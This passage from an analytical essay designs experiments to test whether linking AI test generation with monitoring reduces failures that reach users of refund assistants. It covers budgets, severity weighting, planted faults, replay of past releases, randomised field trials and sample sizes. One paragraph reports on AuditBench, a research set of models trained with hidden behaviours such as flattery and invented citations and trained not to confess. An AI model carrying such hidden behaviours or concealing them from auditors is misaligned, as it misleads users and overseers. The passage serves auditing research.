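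Rehman and Izurieta compared several statistical tests with each other but didn't compare their method with conventional testing. Their method missed a defect that a simple accuracy check might have caught. By their description, the defect seems to have made the network give every image the same label. Since 390 of the 624 test images showed pneumonia, such a network could label at most 62.5% of them correctly.

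The result supports only the claim that statistical metamorphic testing can detect many seeded coding defects in two X-ray classifiers. It is not evidence for Patel's combined framework, because the experiment did not involve adaptive generation, monitoring or a language model. Patel also reports that using several testing frameworks together detects 45% more defects than using one, citing a list of 18 testing tools.

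## What experiment would show an advantage over conventional software testing?

An experiment could give two teams the same money and staff time to test comparable AI systems. One team would combine adaptive test generation with monitoring, and the other would use conventional testing. The combined method would show an advantage if real users then encountered fewer or less severe failures in the system it was used on.

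The experiment needs to measure more than the number of failures each method finds. Frankl and colleagues noted that earlier comparisons had mostly measured the chance that a set of tests reveals at least one failure. They proposed measuring delivered reliability instead, which is how rarely the program fails in use after the team has fixed the problems its tests revealed.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that writes tests meant to fail on a proposed code change if the change contains a bug. Tests written with knowledge of the change produced about four times as many candidate failures as tests written without it. But of 41 candidates that the team took to engineers, only eight were real bugs, and four of those would have led to serious failures. Even these four don't prove an advantage, because a colleague's review or an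 existing test might also have caught them before release.

### Five ways to spend the same budget

The experiment needs five groups of products, called arms. Each product's team gets the same weekly budget, say $2,000, for staff, computing and tool maintenance.

- **Conventional:** a maintained regression suite, hand-written and coverage-guided tests, and ordinary operational alarms.
- **Generation:** the same, plus adaptive test generation.
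- **Monitoring:** the same as conventional, plus AI-specific monitoring, such as a judge model that reads conversations.
- **Unlinked:** both additions, working separately.
- **Linked:** both additions, with confirmed failures from the monitor passed to the generator, which writes variants of them and searches nearby for more.

A team that pays for a generator has less money left for people. At $20 an hour, the conventional team can afford 100 hours of work a week, while a linked team that spends $600 on computing can afford 70. Every team may repair any failure it learns of and write a regression test for it by hand, because good conventional teams already do this. If the unlinked team had to ignore what its monitor found, the comparison would unfairly favor the linked team.

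Suppose the products are all refund assistants with 100,000 conversations a week, and the trial ends with these averages:

| Arm | Escaped failures per week | Fewer than conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 280 | – |
| Generation | 240 | 40 |
| Monitoring | 225 | 55 |
| Unlinked | 200 | 80 |
| Linked | 160 | 120 |

Measuring what the link adds requires comparing the two tools linked and unlinked. If they prevent 120 failures a week when linked and 80 when unlinked, the link prevents 40, although a vendor could truthfully advertise 120 for the linked method. Adding the tools' separate gains would give the wrong baseline. If generation alone prevents 40 failures and monitoring alone prevents 55, the sum is 95, but the unlinked pair prevents only 80 because the tools partly catch the same faults. Using 95 as the baseline would put the value of the link at 25 instead of 40.

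### What to count

The main outcome should be the number of escaped failures in a random sample of each product's real conversations, weighted by severity, with the weights set before the trial. Suppose a false promise costs a shop $60 and a payment to the wrong person costs $500. An assistant that makes 200 false promises a week costs the shop $12,000, while one that makes 150 false promises and ten wrong payments fails less often but costs $14,000.

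Four other measures help explain the result:

- **Distinct confirmed faults per $1,000.** Two failures count as one fault if a single repair stops both.
- **Time to detection.** The clock starts when a version with the fault is released. Faults that a team never finds have to stay in the calculation. Otherwise a team that finds five faults in two days each and misses five others will look faster than a team that finds the same five just as quickly and the other five after 20 days.
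- **False alarms, and the staff hours spent on them.**
- **New failures caused by repairs.** The experimenters run the versions before and after each repair on the same random conversations and count the answers that went from right to wrong.

Human reviewers should confirm the failures without knowing which arm a conversation came from, but with enough information to judge it. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) compared an automated release check with a judge model on 60 test cases from a marketing assistant. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.13, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement arose because the release check counted slow responses and routing errors, which don't show in the text of an answer. For the refund assistant, reviewers would need the order record and the policy as well as the conversation.

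If a judge model helps count failures, it must be one that neither the generator nor the monitor has used. Suppose the shop's judge can detect 180 of the 200 weekly failures. The linked team repairs the faults behind 40 of those 180, but the repairs cause 40 new failures that the judge can't detect. The judge's count falls by 22%, from 180 to 140, although customers still meet 200 failures a week.

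### Planted and historical faults in a laboratory

The cheapest stage uses copies of a system that contain known faults. Each method gets the same budget to look for them. Simulated customers or recorded conversations supply the traffic for the monitor. The experimenters can repeat every run and know exactly which faults each method missed. They can't learn from this stage how often such faults occur in real products, or whether busy employees would act on the alarms.

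If the unlinked method finds 50% of the faults and the linked one 65%, the experiment needs about 170 faults per method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few existing collections are that large, and many of their faults are less realistic than they appear. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues checked 305 faults from five collections. Only 47 were realistic, meaning that the code, the repair and the training data all matched the original report and the data could plausibly come from a real task. In one case, the collection's builders had changed a network with nine outputs into one with 3,557. Jahangirova and colleagues then tried to reproduce 90 faults, including some for which the training data hardly matters. They succeeded with 49, of which 46 behaved consistently over 20 runs. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation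 Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) found that only nine of 58 real faults in another set were reliably reproducible.

Newer collections cover AI agents. *SelfHeal* (Islam, Raza and Wardat, 2026) provides 37 faulty programs with repairs and tests. *AgentBug-Smith* (Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues, 2026) automated the process of reproducing bugs and collected 200, compared with 43 in an earlier collection that took 150 hours to reproduce by hand. Each bug comes with a test that fails before the repair and passes after it. But these bugs are in the harness, the ordinary software around the model, and the tests may replace the model's replies with fixed ones. Such a collection could include an order system that drops the words "sale item", but not an assistant that receives those words and promises a refund anyway. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) comes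 somewhat closer to covering that kind of failure, with reports from four open-source projects of bugs that depend on a particular response from the model.

For faults in the model itself, the best available collection is probably *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. An AI investigator tried to identify each behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58% with the best additional tool. But success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. If a model had learned it from documents describing it, the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. If the model had learned it from example conversations, the tool helped much less, and most of the benefit disappeared when the model was also trained not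 to confess, using the more effective of two methods. An experiment that plants faults in only one way could therefore rank the testing methods wrongly.

Experimenters also have to check that a planted fault is really there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models using criteria set in advance. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unaltered model did. Only seven passed. Without this check, a method would lose points for missing a fault that barely exists.

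A planted fault can also be too easy to detect. In *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), removing key safety rules from an assistant that handles support tickets lowered its compliance with policy by more than 90 percentage points, and the release check caught it. A subtler defect also failed the check, although compliance fell by only two points on one set of tickets. That is about one ticket in a sample of 60, so an unaltered assistant might have failed too. The laboratory therefore needs some copies without planted faults to measure how often each method raises a false alarm.

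### Replaying past releases

In the second stage, the experimenters go through a real product's past releases in order. At each release, they give every method only the code, conversations and failure reports that existed on that date. Each method then writes tests and raises alarms, and the experimenters check which failures in later weeks it would have prevented.

Alshahwan, Harman and colleagues (2024), in *Observation-based unit test generation at Meta*, did something similar for ordinary software. Their tool records what the Instagram app does while it runs and turns the recordings into regression tests. They found that these tests would have caught 13 of 16 launch-blocking problems earlier. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 54% to 96%. A replay of the five arms would also have to measure how many of the same problems each other method would have caught for the same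 money.

A replay uses faults that really happened, so it avoids the main weakness of the laboratory. It has others:

- The history contains only failures that somebody noticed. If a monitor flags a false promise that nobody complained about, the records will wrongly count it as a false alarm, so people have to label a random sample of the old conversations again.
- A recent language model may have read about the failure during training. If the shop's mistake with gifts made the news in May, a generator trained in August may "predict" it from the April release.
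- The history can't respond to the tests. If the linked team would have repaired the gift fault in March, the real April version no longer shows what that team would have released next. A replay can estimate how early a method detects a fault, but it can't show the side effects of repairs.

### A trial with real users

Only a field trial can show whether fewer failures reach users. The experimenters randomly assign whole products to trial arms, because a repair changes the assistant for every customer.

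Without random assignment, the results can mislead badly. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that code changes approved by an automated system called RADAR caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. But RADAR is designed to approve changes that look low-risk, so they would probably have caused fewer incidents under any kind of review. Relying on volunteers creates a similar problem, because teams that ask for a new tool may already be more careful than others. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) reports how many people used a tool instead of estimating its causal effect, because the tool was introduced gradually to people who opted in.

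A company that wants every team to have the link eventually can introduce it in steps. All products start unlinked, and every month a randomly chosen group switches. Each month, the experimenters compare products that have switched with those that haven't, so that Christmas returns or a new model version don't distort the result. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* reports such a trial, in which four stroke centres near Houston adopted AI software that detects blocked arteries in the brain. The researchers chose this design because they couldn't feasibly randomise individual patients. Software companies can run randomised trials too. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) describes one with Google engineers, although it measured their speed. All participants received the same training before the random assignment, which would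 also be sensible here.

No published trial seems to compare linked with unlinked testing. The nearest case is Maiorano's study, in which an automated check examined more than 20 internal releases of the marketing assistant in 38 runs over four weeks. When a release failed, the team used the result to add questions, increasing the total from 59 to 133. The check rejected two versions as severely worse. Maiorano had no control group, and the assistant was still in internal use, so the study can't show how many failures the method kept from customers. The assistant's success rate also fell somewhat as the questions became harder, which is another reason not to measure the outcome with a growing test suite. For monitoring alone, Naveed and colleagues found only nine sources that evaluated it in live production.

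### How many conversations and products?

Suppose the link lowers the failure rate from 0.20% to 0.16%, as in the table of arms. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the formula for comparing two versions of an assistant gives

7.85 · (0.002 · 0.998 + 0.0016 · 0.9984) / (0.002 − 0.0016)² ≈ 176,000

conversations per arm. The constant is 7.85 instead of 8.6 because the trial accepts an 80% chance of detection instead of 90%, although it looks for a change in either direction. If the link halved the failure rate instead, about 23,500 would be enough. To detect a 20% fall in severe failures that occur in only 0.01% of conversations, each arm would need 3.5 million, so a trial can rarely use severe failures alone as its main outcome.

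The formula assumes that the conversations are independent and correctly labelled. But conversations with the same assistant share its prompt, its model and its faults. If m is the number of conversations labelled per product and ρ the correlation between two conversations with the same product, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) · ρ.

When failures are this rare, a correlation of 0.001 means that true failure rates differ considerably between products, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 percentage points around an average of 0.2%. With 10,000 conversations per product, this correlation multiplies the number of conversations needed by 11, so each arm needs about 194 products.

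| Conversations labelled per product | Products per arm | Labelling time per arm, at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 352 | 17,600 hours |
| 10,000 | 194 | 97,000 hours |
| 100,000 | 178 | 890,000 hours |

Labelling more conversations per product soon stops helping. Even with unlimited labels, each arm would need about 176 products to average out the differences between products. No single shop could run this trial. A company that supplies assistants to hundreds of shops might manage it, at least for the linked and unlinked arms. All five arms would take 970 products with 10,000 conversations each, so the generation and monitoring arms are probably better tested in the laboratory and the replay. The field trial would still need a smaller conventional arm to test the claim about the whole package.

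### Making the trial smaller

In a crossover design, each product spends one period linked and one unlinked, in random order, so experimenters can compare it with itself. If a product's true failure rates in the two periods have a correlation of 0.8 apart from the effect of the link, the experiment needs 53 products in total instead of 388. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes plans for similar experiments with AI agents that maintain software. One alternates each type of defect between specialist and generalist agents. Another randomises working schedules within pairs of weeks and accounts for trends and carryover between weeks.

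Carry-over is the main difficulty. If the linked period comes first, the repairs and tests it produced remain after the link is switched off, so the unlinked period looks better than it should. Undoing the repairs would expose customers to known faults.

Another option is to copy each assistant and have one team maintain one version with the link and another team maintain the other without it. The shop then sends each customer to one of the two at random, as in the A/B tests that Zhang and colleagues describe. As long as the teams don't share their findings, nothing learned on one version carries over to the other. With a single pair, the shop could collect 352,000 conversations in under four weeks and establish which version fails less. But two versions maintained in the same way would also differ in failure rate by chance, so the trial still needs dozens of pairs to show that the link made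 the difference.

Two-stage labelling reduces the work for reviewers. A judge model first reads all 10,000 conversations from a product, and people then check everything it flagged plus a random sample of the rest. If the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good conversations, people read about 116 flagged conversations and, say, 1,000 others. Each failure found in the sample counts about ten times, because people read only about a tenth of the unflagged conversations. Sampling adds uncertainty, which raises the number of products needed from 194 to 210 per arm, but total labelling time falls from 194,000 hours to about 23,400.

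The sample of unflagged conversations is needed in both arms. The linked team will tend to fix the kinds of failure that judge models detect, so the judge may miss a larger share of the failures that remain in that arm.

A trial that combined pairs of copies with two-stage labelling would need about 69 products and 7,700 hours of review, or $154,000 at $20 an hour. This estimate again assumes a correlation of 0.8, so the experimenters should first run a small pilot to measure it.

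### What would count against the method?

The experimenters should register the main comparison, linked against unlinked, before the trial starts, as OpenAI did with its forecasts. They should also state which results would count as evidence against the method:

- The linked and unlinked arms have about the same number of escaped failures. In a trial with 194 products per arm, a measured difference of zero would come with a 95% interval from about 14% fewer failures to 14% more, which rules out the 20% fall. With 50 products per arm, the interval would be about 28% either way and the question would stay open.
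- Linked teams find many more faults, but customers meet as many failures as before. The generator is then probably finding faults that rarely matter in use.
- Failures become rarer, but the remaining ones are more severe, or the repairs cause new failures that cancel out the gain.
- The advantage appears in a judge model's counts and disappears when people check the conversations blind.
- The conventional team does as well as the linked one when it can spend the whole $2,000 on people.

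If the linked arm beats the conventional one but not the unlinked one, a company should consider buying both tools without connecting them. The experiment should also measure how much the effect varies between products. Frankl and colleagues point out that a reliable modest improvement can be preferable to a method that is better on average but unpredictable.

### Will the result be out of date?

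In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) object that conventional trials of medical AI often take several years from design to publication, and the models may change faster than that. The correct answers can also change. In 2016, new international guidelines redefined sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and models trained on the old definition performed erratically when researchers tested them against the new one.

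This trial tests a way of working, which should cope well with new models. The comparison remains fair if the supplier introduces a new model in both arms on the same day. The trial can also be fairly short. A shop with 100,000 conversations a week has 10,000 in less than a day, so the teams spend most of the trial working through several releases before the count.

Fosset and colleagues recommend borrowing from platform trials, which stay open while treatments enter and leave. For example, if a better test generator appears in June, some products switch to it, and the experimenters compare them only with unlinked products from June onwards. Routine monitoring can then show when a new comparison is needed. Fosset and colleagues wrote about models that predict medical risks, and they consider their framework insufficient on its own for language models, whose answers to the same question vary.

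Even with these designs, an effect measured with one generation of models may not hold for the next. Better models could also make the trial much harder to run. If the failure rate falls from 0.2% to 0.02%, detecting a further 20% reduction would take about 1.8 million conversations per arm. That reduction would prevent only four false promises per shop each week, worth $240, compared with 40 at today's rate.
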